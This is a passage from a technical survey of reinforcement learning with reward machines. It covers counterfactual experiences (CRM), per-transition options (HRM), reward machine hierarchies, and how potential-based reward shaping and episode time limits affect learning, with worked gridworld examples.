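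CRM's main advantage is that it is easy to add to an existing learner. Deep Q-networks and similar methods store past experiences in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it, so adding CRM only requires putting the extra experiences in the buffer. Toro Icarte and colleagues did not find a clear way to combine QRM with DDPG, a method for continuous actions such as the forces on a robot's joints.

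### How the ending affects the updates

Each counterfactual experience needs its own flag for whether the episode has ended. On the trip without coffee, the counterfactual episode ends with a delivery while the real episode continues. On a real delivery, the episode ends for $u_1$, but the experience for $u_0$ describes an agent that has arrived without coffee and still has to fetch it, so its target must include the value of $\langle 4,u_0\rangle$.

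In Toro Icarte and colleagues' released code, *rm_environment.py* computes the flag separately for each experience. The flag is true if either that experience's copy of the machine or the environment has reached a terminal state.

Storing a single terminal flag for all the experiences from a step can cause a lasting error. *Exploiting Reward Machines with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Domains*, by Sun and Lespérance, does this in its pseudocode, and the flag indicates only whether the environment state is terminal. Taken literally, the flag would be false for a delivery in the corridor, because cell 4 is an ordinary cell. If the values in a table start at 2, the target for the delivery would be $1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.8$ instead of 1. Further training would not correct this error, because CRM creates no experiences that start in a terminal machine state, so the starting value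 of 2 would never be updated.

How the machine ends also determines what the learner gets from every other step. The table again uses the move from cell 3 to cell 4, with $\gamma = 0.9$.

| Ending | What follows the counterfactual delivery | Correct value of delivering | Extra experience on every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal state | Nothing | 1 | None |
| Unrewarded sink | The sink | 1 | Reward 0 in the sink |
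| Sink giving 1 per step | The sink | 10 | Reward 1 in the sink |
| Resetting loop | $\langle 4,u_0\rangle$ | 2.13 | None |

With a rewarded sink, the learner gets a rewarded experience on every step from the start of training, even if the agent has never made a delivery. If the sink's values start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5, each full round of updates closes 5% of the gap to 10, so the values pass 5 after 14 rounds. In plain Q-learning, those rounds can't begin until the agent actually enters the sink. CRM should therefore speed up learning even when rewarding the sink is a mistake, as in the corridor where it made the minor errand worth more than the major one.

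QRM helps with an unrewarded sink in a different way. In the 2018 coffee machine, starting values of 2 made the sink look valuable until enough updates lowered them. QRM makes those updates on every step, not only after deliveries. Steps taken in a sink also update the values for fetching and delivering coffee. With a terminal state, the learner has to start a new episode to get more experience.

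In deep reinforcement learning, though, sinks take up space in the replay buffer with experiences in which the agent's choice of action makes no difference. If the reward machine for the coffee task has two ordinary states and a sink, at least a third of the experiences in the buffer come from the sink.

The released code discards some experiences that could never occur. It keeps a machine state only if the label on the previous step could have led to it from some machine state. In the corridor, this rule removes exactly the two impossible pairs. Entering the coffee cell always leaves the machine in $u_1$, so the code drops the experience for $u_0$ on the next step. Entering the office never leaves the machine in $u_1$, so the code drops the experience for $u_1$ on the next step.

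The filter looks back only one step and starts afresh in each episode, so it can miss pairs that are impossible for longer-term reasons. For example, if the coffee were behind a one-way door, the agent could never carry it in the rooms before the door, but the filter would still let those experiences through. These experiences waste computation but don't make the other values wrong.

### The 2022 experiments

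In 2022, Toro Icarte and colleagues compared CRM with plain learning on the product and with HRM, which learns one sub-policy per machine transition. They used three main environments:

- **Office gridworld.** The four tasks were to deliver coffee, deliver mail, deliver both, and patrol A, B, C and D, each time without breaking a decoration. The agent switched to the next task after every episode. Each method had 60 independent runs.
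- **Minecraft-like grid.** The ten tasks involved collecting materials and making things from them, such as a bridge. Each method had six trials on each of ten random maps.
- **Water world.** The agent had to touch coloured balls in a given order as they bounced around a box. In the strictest tasks, touching a ball of the wrong colour meant failure. Positions and speeds are continuous, so the learners used double deep Q-networks instead of tables. Each method had two trials on each of ten random maps.

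The researchers also ran each environment with a single task. They measured average reward per step, relative to an optimal policy in the grids and to the best run in the water world.

CRM reached the best policies in all three environments, HRM came second and plain learning came last. HRM usually improved faster than CRM at first but settled on worse policies. In the office, the gap between CRM and plain Q-learning was smaller with one task than with four, because with four CRM could use each step to learn about all of them. The gap was much larger in the Minecraft-like grid, where rewards are rarer and plain Q-learning made almost no progress.

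CRM also did more computation on every step, which may explain some of its lead. In the water world, plain learning trained on 32 stored experiences per step, while CRM trained on 32 for each machine state. Comparing CRM with a plain learner that trained on as many real experiences per step would have been a better test of whether the counterfactual ones helped.

The extra updates take time, as the average runtimes show.

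| Experiment | Plain learning | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, one task | 2.5 s | 11.9 s | 16.1 s |
| Office, four tasks | 2.9 s | 32.1 s | 38.6 s |
| Minecraft-like grid, one task | 0.9 min | 6.3 min | 8.8 min |
| Minecraft-like grid, ten tasks | 1.3 min | 49.2 min | 62.4 min |
| Water world, one task | 3.1 h | 3.4 h | 3.8 h |
| Water world, ten tasks | 3.1 h | 23.4 h | 37.1 h |

With several tasks, CRM creates an experience for every state of every task's machine, so its runtime rises steeply, to 38 times that of plain learning in the Minecraft-like grid. With one task in the water world, CRM took only 10% longer than plain learning, because a graphics processor can handle the larger batches in parallel.

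Whether the extra computation matters depends on whether experience or computing time is scarcer. A real robot takes far longer to move than to update a table, so the extra updates add little time. In a fast simulation of the office task, a plain learner could take nearly five times as many steps as CRM in the same time. But more steps don't always help. On the back-and-forth task with the cheetah-like robot, plain DDPG was still no better than random after 30 million steps and more than three days of computation. With CRM, the robot averaged nine laps per episode by the end of training.

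Results also depend on the underlying learner. Sun and Lespérance combined CRM with soft actor-critic (SAC), a newer method for continuous actions that rewards varied behaviour to encourage exploration. On the same back-and-forth task, SAC with CRM reached the level of DDPG with CRM in 150,000 steps, while DDPG took up to 20 times as long. SAC also completed about 11 laps in its best episodes, three more than DDPG.

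### Extending CRM to richer machines

Researchers have since applied counterfactual experience to machines with more memory, where the number of possible machine configurations becomes a problem.

In the pushdown machines of Varricchione and colleagues, each configuration includes a machine state and a stack. Their version of CRM creates an experience for every combination of a machine state and a stack that the agent has seen so far. On the eight-delivery task, the agents with counterfactual updates learned fastest. One agent that could see the whole stack learned the task with these updates but never with plain Q-learning.

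The same method failed on the larger treasure mazes, where the stack records the agent's path. If two machine states are in use and the agent has seen 10,000 different stacks, every step requires 20,000 updates. Training episodes timed out before the agent could finish. Plain Q-learning had learned three mazes using just the top stack symbol, but the agents with counterfactual updates learned only the smallest of them.

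Roy and colleagues avoid this growth in their timed machines by limiting which experiences they create. They vary the machine state, the clock values and the length of the agent's wait, but use only waits that would trigger a transition and clock values close to the real ones, typically less than 5 units away. With two clocks and a limit of 4 units, that leaves at most 81 combinations of clock values, instead of the 256 possible in the taxi example. Learning with these experiences gave consistently higher returns than learning without counterfactuals. Changing the length of the wait is valid in their model because the environment doesn't change while the agent waits. In traffic, a longer wait could lead to a different next state.

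*Leveraging Reward Machines for Efficient Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Aronis, Dastani and colleagues, 2026) applies CRM to agents with two goals and no fixed way to weigh one against the other. The learner looks for the Pareto front, the set of outcomes where doing better on one goal would mean doing worse on the other. The environment is a 5-by-5 grid with two buttons, A and B. One goal is to press A, B, B and the other B, A, A. Each goal's machine ends in a terminal state, an unrewarded sink or a resetting loop, so the experiments also test CRM with different endings. Each learner had 50,000 steps, and the results are averages over 30 runs.

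| Ending for A, B, B | Ending for B, A, A | Plain learner finds | CRM learner finds | Runtime, plain and CRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | Terminal | Whole front | Whole front, sooner | 0.5 and 0.8 min |
| Sink | Sink | Whole front | Whole front, sooner | 0.6 and 1.2 min |
| Terminal | Loop | Whole front | Whole front, sooner | 2.0 and 4.3 min |
| Sink | Loop | A couple of points | Whole front | 1.0 and 4.6 min |
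| Loop | Loop | Part of the front | Whole front | 3.0 and 7.5 min |

In the third row, completing A, B, B ends the episode and therefore the reward from the other goal. The efficient policies differ in how many times the agent repeats B, A, A before it completes A, B, B. In the fourth row, the agent can return to the loop after completing A, B, B. The plain learner soon found a policy that completed A, B, B early. Its estimates for policies that started with more rounds of B, A, A always lagged behind, so it wrongly ranked them as worse on both goals.

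With two loops, CRM found the whole front, but the plain learner's final policies scored higher on two of the three quality measures. Aronis and colleagues attribute this to the tests, which stopped after 200 steps even though the CRM policies were optimized for an endless run.

Voloshin and colleagues use counterfactual replay for goals that require a condition to hold or recur forever. In their automaton for "eventually reach the yellow zone and stay there", the agent has to guess when it has arrived for good. If the agent is in the yellow zone but hasn't yet made the guess, the learner can still create an experience in which it has already guessed. The learner can also practise making the guess without taking a step in the environment.

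*Do It for HER* (2026) combines CRM with hindsight experience replay, which learns from failed attempts by treating a state the agent did reach as if it had been the goal. Each run produces one copy per automaton state and a second version of each copy with a changed goal, so a four-state automaton gives eight artificial runs. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies counterfactual replay separately to each agent's automaton. Reward depends on whether the automaton is in an accepting state when the episode ends. The method keeps the recorded events fixed and recomputes the automaton's states from other starting states, so a run that failed can count as a success from a different start.

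### When CRM does not help

CRM changes the machine state in each experience but not the environment states the agent visited. It helps most when an agent pursuing one subgoal happens to achieve another, as when the cheetah robot reaches one end of its track while trying to reach the other.

Toro Icarte and colleagues designed a second cheetah task in which CRM doesn't make the reward easier to find. The robot has to run past points B, C, D and E to reach F, where it receives the only positive reward, and a counterfactual experience can include that reward only if the robot physically reaches F. CRM helped the robot reach F in 120 steps in only some of the 20 runs. HRM did best, with the robot reaching F in fewer than 90 steps.

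CRM also adds little if the environment state already determines the machine state. For example, if the agent's observation includes a "carrying coffee" flag, a state with the flag off can never occur with $u_1$. *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic* (2024) makes this criticism of the replay method of Voloshin and colleagues, but calls the method very strong when each environment state can occur with several automaton states. Replay also helps when the automaton has a failure sink, since the learner can continue from a failed run as if the failure had not happened.

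The learner must be able to use actions that its current policy might not have chosen. Q-learning, DDPG and SAC can do this, but on-policy methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) are designed for actions sampled from the current policy, and in a counterfactual experience the agent chose its action for a different machine state. Sun and Lespérance tried CRM with PPO and got very poor results. Voloshin and colleagues report gains from counterfactual replay with a policy-gradient learner, so the problem may not affect every method that adjusts a policy directly.

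CRM can make a learner worse. Sun and Lespérance found that TD3, an improved version of DDPG, worked well on the easier cheetah tasks by itself but failed with CRM. They suggest this may be because TD3 uses the lower of two value estimates, which may undervalue the actions that change the machine state, and because it adds noise to the actions in its learning targets. Using the lower estimate can't be the whole explanation, because their SAC learner does this too and was the best of the methods they tested.

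## Learning one sub-policy per machine transition

The coffee task is to fetch coffee and then deliver it, and the reward machine already marks where the first part ends. Hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM), a method by Toro Icarte and colleagues, learns a separate policy for each transition of the machine, plus an upper policy that chooses which transition to attempt next. Because of this division, HRM often settles on a worse policy than CRM.

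### Options

The sub-policies are options, which Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define as triples $\langle \mathcal{I}, \pi, \beta\rangle$:

- $\mathcal{I}$ is the initiation set, the states in which the agent may start the option.
- $\pi$ is the policy that chooses actions while the option runs.
- $\beta(s)$ is the probability that the option stops when the agent reaches state $s$.

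An option for opening a door, for example, can start only where there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it. The option stops when the door is open or the episode ends. An ordinary action is an option that always lasts one step.

When an option stops, a policy over options picks the next one. The result is a semi-Markov decision process, in which the time between decisions varies.

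### How HRM learns

HRM has one option for each pair of machine states $\langle u, u_t\rangle$ that a transition connects, including self-loops. The option can start whenever the machine is in $u$. It stops as soon as the environment reaches a terminal state or the machine leaves $u$, even if the machine enters a state other than $u_t$.

For the task of delivering both coffee and mail, the machine has four ordinary states and HRM has nine options. Two options fetch the first item, two fetch the remaining item, one goes to the office, and four stay in the current machine state. At the start, the upper policy can choose to fetch whichever item is closer.

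Each option has its own reward. For a step from $s$ to $s'$ that takes the machine from $u$ to $u'$, it is

$$r_{u,u_t}(s,a,s') = \delta_r(u)(s,a,s') + \begin{cases} r^+ & \text{if } u' = u_t \neq u,\\ r^- & \text{if } u_t \neq u \text{ and } u' \notin \{u, u_t\},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An option receives the bonus $r^+$ for causing the intended transition and the penalty $r^-$ for causing a different one. In their grid experiments, Toro Icarte and colleagues set $r^+$ to 1 and $r^-$ to 0, so an option that caused the wrong transition lost its chance of the bonus but received no further penalty.

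The option's Q-function moves towards the target

$$r_{u,u_t}(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} \tilde q_{u,u_t}(s',a'),$$

or towards the reward alone if the option stops. As in CRM, the learner makes this update for every option on every step, whatever state the machine is really in.

The upper policy has a separate Q-function, $\tilde q(s,u,u_t)$, which the learner updates only when an option stops. Suppose the option started in $\langle s,u\rangle$, ran for $k$ steps with machine rewards $r_0, \dots, r_{k-1}$, and stopped in $\langle s',u'\rangle$. The target is then

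$$\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \gamma^i r_i + \gamma^k \max_{u_t'} \tilde q(s',u',u_t'),$$

without the last term if the episode has ended. The factor $\gamma^k$ makes a long option less attractive than a short one that leads to the same place. The bonus and penalty don't appear in this target, because only the machine's own reward counts at the upper level.

In the four-cell corridor, with $\gamma = 0.9$, delivering from cell 1 takes three steps with rewards 0, 0 and 1, so the target is $0.9^2 = 0.81$. Fetching the coffee from cell 2 takes one step with no reward, so its target is $0.9 \times 0.81 = 0.729$. Plain Q-learning on the product finds the same values.

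The paper's pseudocode and the released code use different stopping conditions for an option that starts in $\bar u$. The pseudocode stops the option if its next machine state differs from $u$, the real machine's current state, while *rm_environment.py* stops it if that next state differs from $\bar u$. The code matches the paper's formal definition, which the description above follows.

The pseudocode's version would make the counterfactual updates wrong. Suppose the agent moves from cell 2 to cell 3 without coffee. The delivery option starts in $u_1$, and this move doesn't change its machine state, so the option should continue and its target should include the value of cell 3. In the pseudocode, the option would stop because $u_1$ differs from the real state $u_0$, and the target would be 0. Updates from moves made without coffee would then erase everything the option had learned except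 its final move.

The code also applies $r^-$ when the environment ends an option early and when a self-loop option leaves its state. Neither makes a difference if $r^-$ is 0.

### The nearest coffee

HRM can converge to a worse policy than CRM even in a small grid with a table of values and unlimited training. The office gridworld has two coffee stations, and the best route to the office doesn't go through the one closest to the agent's starting point. But the option for fetching coffee gets the same bonus at either station, so discounting teaches it to go to the closer one. Toro Icarte and colleagues call the option policies myopic because they ignore what happens after the transition.

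Suppose the corridor is longer, with one coffee station three cells left of the start, another five cells right of it, and the office nine cells right of it. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a bonus of 1, the values are as follows.

| Route | Steps to deliver | Value to the fetching option | Return from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left station, then office | 15 | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| Right station, then office | 9 | 0.66 | 0.43 |

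The option goes left, away from the office. A larger bonus would multiply both of the option's values by the same number and leave the choice unchanged. The upper policy can't correct the mistake, because it can choose to fetch coffee but not which station to use. The designer could give the machine two "coffee in hand" states, one for each station, so that HRM would learn two options, but this requires knowing in advance that the choice of station matters.

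*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* distinguishes two kinds of optimality. A policy is hierarchically optimal if it earns the most reward of all policies that fit the hierarchy. It is recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it. Going left for coffee is recursively optimal but not hierarchically optimal.

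The paper's example is a robot that has to leave a room by one of two doors and receives a reward of −1 for each move. The goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower one. If leaving by either door counts the same, the robot uses whichever is closer. If the exits have rewards of −2 and −6, the robot chooses the door that makes the whole trip shortest. However, the programmer rarely knows these numbers. An algorithm can estimate them by solving the hierarchical problem repeatedly, but this may take as long as solving the original problem without a hierarchy.

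Recursive optimality has one practical advantage. A sub-policy that ignores what comes next can serve in any task that contains the same subtask.

### Laps and a long run

How much this shortsightedness hurts performance depends on the shape of the machine, as the two cheetah-robot tasks of Toro Icarte and colleagues show. The robot has six joints, and both tasks include a small penalty for using force.

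In the first task, running back and forth between A and B, HRM completed about six laps by the end of training, compared with CRM's nine. The reward machine for this task is a loop with no terminal state, so every arrival is also the start of a run in the opposite direction. HRM's option for reaching B gets the same bonus whatever the robot's speed on arrival, so it learns to arrive at full speed. The robot then overshoots by several steps before it can turn around. With CRM, the robot brakes before it arrives because CRM's values include the reward for later laps.

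HRM did better than CRM in the second task, the run past B, C, D and E to F. This machine is a chain of six states. HRM gives a bonus at each of the five points, so the robot doesn't have to reach F by chance before it can learn anything. Arriving at C at full speed also helps the robot reach D, which lies further along in the same direction. Combining the best policy for each stretch therefore gives nearly the best policy for the whole run.

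How much HRM loses depends partly on how the machine ends. An option that leads to a terminal state can safely ignore the future, so if the first task had ended at B, arriving at full speed would have been right. In a resetting loop, every option has a successor. The loss can still be zero, as in the four-cell corridor, where there is only one coffee cell and one office cell, so each option always leaves the agent in the same place.

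### Preparing for the next subtask

*Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) makes each sub-policy's reward depend on the length of the whole episode. The reward for completing a subtask is 1 if the episode matches the shortest one so far, and less if it is longer. If there are no other rewards, an episode $\Delta K$ steps too long gives $\gamma^{\Delta K + 1}$, down to a floor the designer chooses.

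In the corridor with two coffee stations, going left makes the episode six steps too long, so fetching coffee there gives a reward of $0.9^7$, or 0.48. Discounted to the start, this reward is worth 0.39, compared with 0.66 for the station on the right. The agent therefore goes right, as long as it has tried that route at least once.

Levina and colleagues tested this in the water world, where the agent may need to slow down before touching one ball to reach the next. With a fixed reward of 1 per subtask, the agent learned about as quickly but settled on worse policies. They used a fixed reward in the grid experiments because they considered the subtasks there independent. That seems doubtful for their office environment, which has more than one coffee machine, so the agent could again make the mistake of choosing the nearest one.

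Their method, CoRM, also needs far fewer sub-policies. Suppose an agent has eight errands to do in any order. A reward machine with a state for each set of completed errands has 1,024 transitions between different states, and HRM would learn an option for each. CoRM learns only eight policies, one per errand. It chooses the next errand by comparing the fewest steps it has ever needed to finish the task after each choice.

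In a grid task with up to eight boxes to deliver, CoRM learned faster than CRM, which uses ordinary reward machines and ran out of memory beyond five boxes. Levina and colleagues say that CoRM converges to an optimal solution in deterministic environments. If chance affects episode length, a lucky run could set a standard that no policy can reliably match.

Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, take a different approach, which is close to the MAXQ remedy. When an option stops, its target includes the upper level's current value for the state it has reached:

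$$R(s,a) + \gamma\Bigl[(1-\beta(s'))\,V^{lo}(s') + \beta(s') \max_{\omega} V^{hi}(s',\omega)\Bigr],$$

where $V^{lo}$ is the option's own value and $V^{hi}(s',\omega)$ is the upper level's value for option $\omega$. In HRM, this would replace the fixed bonus. Fetching coffee from the left station would then be worth 0.23 and from the right station 0.43, which are the true returns. The price is that the option depends on what follows it, so it is harder to reuse in another task.

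Liu and Jing also distinguish this kind of problem from a second source of loss. An agent that always finishes its current option can't respond to surprises. If the agent slips on its way to the coffee and lands next to the mail, it may do better to switch. They calculate the following returns in a small grid with a reward of −1 per step.

| Upper policy trained for | Agent finishes each option | Agent chooses again on every step |
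|---|---|---|
| Finishing each option | −12 | −11 |
| Choosing again on every step | −14 | −8 |

Letting the agent switch saves one step without any retraining, and retraining the upper policy for switching saves three more. But the retrained policy does worst if the agent has to finish each option. HRM would need changes before its agent could switch, because it updates the upper values only for states where an option started. Switching wouldn't help with the two coffee stations, since there is still only one option for fetching coffee.

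### Options for staying put

Toro Icarte and colleagues left the self-loop options out of their experiments because no optimal upper policy in those environments would need one. They also left out options that lead to bad terminal states, such as the one for breaking a decoration. Removing self-loop options assumes that the agent never does better by staying in a machine state than by leaving it.

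This assumption fails for "never break a decoration" when the machine gives 0 on safe steps and −1 for the first breakage. If the designer removes only the self-loops, the only option left in the starting state is to break a decoration, which gives a reward of $-1 + r^+$. If the bonus $r^+$ is above 1, the agent learns to break a decoration.

It also fails in a rewarded sink, where the only transition is a self-loop. With self-loops switched off, *rm_environment.py* creates no option for the sink, so when the agent reaches it, looking up the available options causes an error.

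Keeping the self-loop option causes a different problem. The option stops only when the machine leaves the state, which never happens in a sink. The upper policy learns only when an option stops, so its estimate for the sink keeps its starting value unless something ends the episode. If all estimates start at 2 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the final move of a coffee delivery has the following targets.

| Ending | Correct value | HRM's target |
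|---|---|---|
| Terminal state | 1 | 1 |
| Unrewarded sink | 1 | 2.8 |
| Sink giving 1 per step | 10 | 2.8 |
| Resetting loop | 2.13 | 2.13, after enough training |

The upper policy can't distinguish between the two sinks, even though one gives a reward on every step and the other gives none. If another errand were worth 5, HRM would choose it over a delivery whose true value is 10.

The simplest fix is to end the self-loop option after one step. The upper policy then gets an update on every step in the sink, and its estimate moves towards 10 if the sink is rewarded and 0 if it isn't. Sutton and colleagues also allow options that time out after a set number of steps, and these would work too.

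### Machines that call other machines

HRM has two levels, but many tasks contain subtasks that have subtasks of their own. Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchies of Reward Machines*, let a transition in one machine call another machine, much as a computer program calls a subroutine. (They also use the abbreviation HRM, but for the hierarchy itself.)

In one of their tasks, set in a Minecraft-like grid, the agent makes a book. It has to make paper and leather, in either order, and then complete one last step. Paper and leather each have their own small machine, and the top machine, called the root, calls them:

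1. When the agent observes the first event needed for paper, the root calls the paper machine. A stack records which state the root should enter afterwards.
2. The paper machine reads the next labels until it reaches its accepting state.
3. Control returns to the root, which moves to the recorded state. The episode continues, and the agent has received no reward from the environment.
4. The root calls the leather machine in the same way.
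5. When the root reaches its own accepting state, the agent receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends.

Acceptance therefore ends the episode only in the root machine, but reaching a rejecting state in any machine makes the whole task fail. A machine can't call itself, directly or through other machines, so the chain of calls always ends.

Every hierarchy has an equivalent single machine, but that machine can be exponentially larger. Suppose the lowest machine waits for two events in order, and each machine above it calls the one below twice. Ten such machines have 30 states in total, while the equivalent single machine has to track a sequence of 1,024 events.

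The learner uses two kinds of option. One takes ordinary actions until a particular event occurs, and the other runs a called machine until it accepts. The policy for choosing calls within a machine gets a reward of 1 when that machine accepts. Its learning target includes nothing from after that point, so acceptance works like a terminal state for this policy even though the episode continues. The agent may therefore make paper far from the leather. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues note that their policies are only recursively optimal.

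The upper levels learn only from options that achieved their goal, which makes training more stable while the lower levels are still unreliable. But this also hides failures, so the stored experiences don't distinguish a call that always succeeds from one that succeeds half the time.

When the machines were written by hand, agents learned faster with a hierarchy than with the equivalent single machine. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues also learned hierarchies from recorded events, starting with the simplest tasks. For a task with two levels, finding the hierarchy took 1.5 seconds on average, while finding a single machine took 3.2 seconds with the same method and between 17 and 348 seconds with three others. Sub-policies from simpler tasks also helped the agent explore. In a four-room grid with lava, an agent using only ordinary actions needed 128 times as many episodes as one using these sub-policies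 to collect the successful runs for one task.

Not all remedies for two-level learners carry over to deeper hierarchies. Liu and Jing prove that with only two levels, choosing again on every step can't hurt an optimally trained upper policy. They give a counterexample with more levels, where interrupting a subtask from above lowers its value because the levels have different rewards.

*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) uses language models to produce rewards for several levels of behaviour from a person's description. It aims to capture how the person wants the agent to carry out a long task, and contrasts this with hierarchies of reward machines, whose main purpose is faster learning.

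## Reward shaping, time limits and end-of-episode flags

Training code can change the reward the designer chose. Many implementations add rewards to speed up learning, and most stop each episode at a time limit. Both are harmless if the code handles them correctly, but a small mistake can teach an agent to break a decoration instead of looking for coffee.

### Shaping with potentials

Reward shaping gives the agent extra rewards for intermediate progress. In the safe form, the designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to each state. A step from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra

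$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Ng and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged for any choice of potentials. They also proved that extra rewards of any other form can make a worse policy optimal in some environments.

The reason is that the extra rewards nearly all cancel. Over a run of $N$ steps, they add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0).$$

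The potentials of all states between $s_0$ and $s_N$ cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the run never ends and $\gamma$ is below 1, $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ shrinks to 0, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent can't influence this term, so shaping changes the return of every run from a given start by the same amount. An agent riding a bicycle in circles would earn nothing from this shaping, because it would lose as much riding away from the goal as it gained riding toward it.

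### Computing the potentials from the machine

Camacho and colleagues compute the potentials automatically. Some of them had earlier based a potential on the smallest number of transitions between an automaton state and an accepting one. The later method treats the machine as a small MDP, as in the test for reward after completion. Starting from $v(u)=0$ for every state, it repeats the update

$$v(u) \leftarrow \max_{\sigma}\bigl[\delta_r(u,\sigma)+\gamma\,v(\delta_u(u,\sigma))\bigr]$$

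until the values stop changing, and then sets $\Phi(s,u)=-v(u)$. This works only for simple reward machines, because it ignores the environment's states and actions.

For the coffee machine with $\gamma = 0.9$, the value is 1 with coffee in hand and 0.9 without. The potentials are the negatives of these values, −1.0 and −0.9, and terminal states have potential 0.

| Machine state | Event | Machine's reward | Shaping reward | Total |
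|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | nothing | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| No coffee | coffee | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No coffee | decoration | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Coffee in hand | nothing | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Coffee in hand | office | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Coffee in hand | decoration | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The discounted totals are in the right order, even though these numbers give the agent a reward for loitering, ten times as much for breaking a decoration, and nothing for fetching the coffee. An example is the four-cell corridor with a decoration added one step from the start.

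| What the agent does | Original return | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers the coffee on step 4 | 0.729 | 1.629 |
| Waits forever without coffee | 0 | 0.9 |
| Fetches the coffee, then waits forever | 0 | 0.9 |
| Breaks the decoration at once | 0 | 0.9 |

Every return has risen by 0.9, which is $-\Phi$ at the start, so delivering the coffee is still optimal.

Toro Icarte and colleagues explain the method by saying that the agent has an incentive to fetch coffee because waiting earns more with it (0.1) than without it (0.09). Over an endless run, however, this incentive is zero, because the agent gives up 0.09 on the step when it picks up the coffee, and the extra 0.01 on every later step has a discounted value of exactly 0.09.

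Shaping can still change how fast the agent learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as one without shaping whose initial Q-values are higher by $\Phi$. With the initial values of 2 from the grid experiments and potentials of −0.9 and −1.0, shaping was equivalent to starting at 1.1 without coffee and 1.0 with it. Those values are still optimistic, since the true ones can't exceed 0.9 and 1, but they are much closer to the true values than 2 is. This may be why shaping helped Q-learning and CRM in the grids, though it didn't help in the water world and it made HRM worse.

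The same argument suggests that the minus sign in $\Phi = -v$ suits high initial values. If the table started at 0, the shaping would be equivalent to starting at −0.9 and −1.0. Actions the agent had already tried would then tend to look better than untried ones, which discourages exploration. With $\Phi = v$, the shaping would be equivalent to starting at 0.9 and 1.0, which is just optimistic enough.

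A reward can also preserve the optimal policy but stop the agent from finding it. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* tests this with a small penalty instead of potentials. The agent has to discover an invisible path, and each step off the path sends it back to the start and incurs a penalty of 1/128. An agent that knows the path never incurs the penalty, so the optimal policy stays the same. Without the penalty, five types of network with memory succeeded in 14% to 20% of episodes. With it, none of them succeeded unless they also received a bonus for exploring.

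### Why terminal potentials should be zero

Toro Icarte and colleagues consider it undesirable that breaking a decoration earns a shaping reward. Lowering the potential of the terminal state that follows a breakage would fix this but change the task. When an episode stops at $s_N$, the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ stays in the return, so each terminal potential acts like a real reward for ending there.

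*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Entering the first is worth $1000\gamma$ and entering the second is worth $100+10\gamma$, so the agent wrongly prefers the first whenever $\gamma$ is above 10/99.

Toro Icarte and colleagues require all terminal states to have equal potentials, but with discounting this isn't quite enough. Suppose every terminal state in the corridor had a potential of 10. Breaking the decoration on the first step would add $0.9\times 10 = 9$ to the return, while delivering on the fourth would add 6.56. The shaped returns would be 9.9 and 8.19, so the agent would break the decoration. A terminal potential of 0 adds nothing to the return, no matter when the episode ends, and value iteration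 on the machine already assigns this potential to terminal states.

If the run continues in a sink instead of terminating, and the shaping stays on, each step there earns a shaping reward of $(\gamma-1)\Phi$, where $\Phi$ is the sink's potential. The discounted sum of these rewards exactly cancels the leftover term for any value of $\Phi$.

### When a time limit counts as an ending

Now suppose the code stops every episode after 10 steps and treats this as a true ending, but keeps the usual potentials for the last state. An agent that waits without coffee collects

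$$0.09\,(1+0.9+\dots+0.9^9) = 0.9\,(1-0.9^{10}) \approx 0.586.$$

| What the agent does | Original return | Shaped return with the 10-step limit |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers the coffee on step 4 | 0.729 | 1.629 |
| Breaks the decoration at once | 0 | 0.9 |
| Waits without coffee | 0 | 0.586 |
| Fetches the coffee on step 1, then waits | 0 | 0.551 |

The three failures are no longer equal. Breaking the decoration is now the best of them, and fetching the coffee but running out of time is worse than never fetching it.

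Delivery is still the best choice in the short corridor, but it may not be in a harder environment. Suppose an attempted delivery takes all 10 steps, and a failed attempt ends with the coffee still in hand. The agent then does better by breaking a decoration immediately, unless the attempt succeeds at least 47% of the time. In the original task, attempting the delivery is better whenever it has any chance of succeeding.

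Grześ points out that a step limit turns every state where a run might stop into a terminal state. He recommends setting the potential of the last state to 0 for that run. The final waiting step then earns 0.9 instead of 0.09, which brings the total back to 0.9.

This correction is right only if the learner also gives the last state a value of 0. If the learner bootstraps from the last state, it has to keep that state's potential. The table shows the learning target for the final waiting step, assuming that waiting forever has its correct shaped value of 0.9.

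| Does the learner bootstrap? | Potential of the last state | Target |
|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | 0.9 (correct) |
| No | −0.9 | 0.09 |
| Yes | −0.9 | 0.9 (correct) |
| Yes | 0 | 1.71 |

### Termination and truncation

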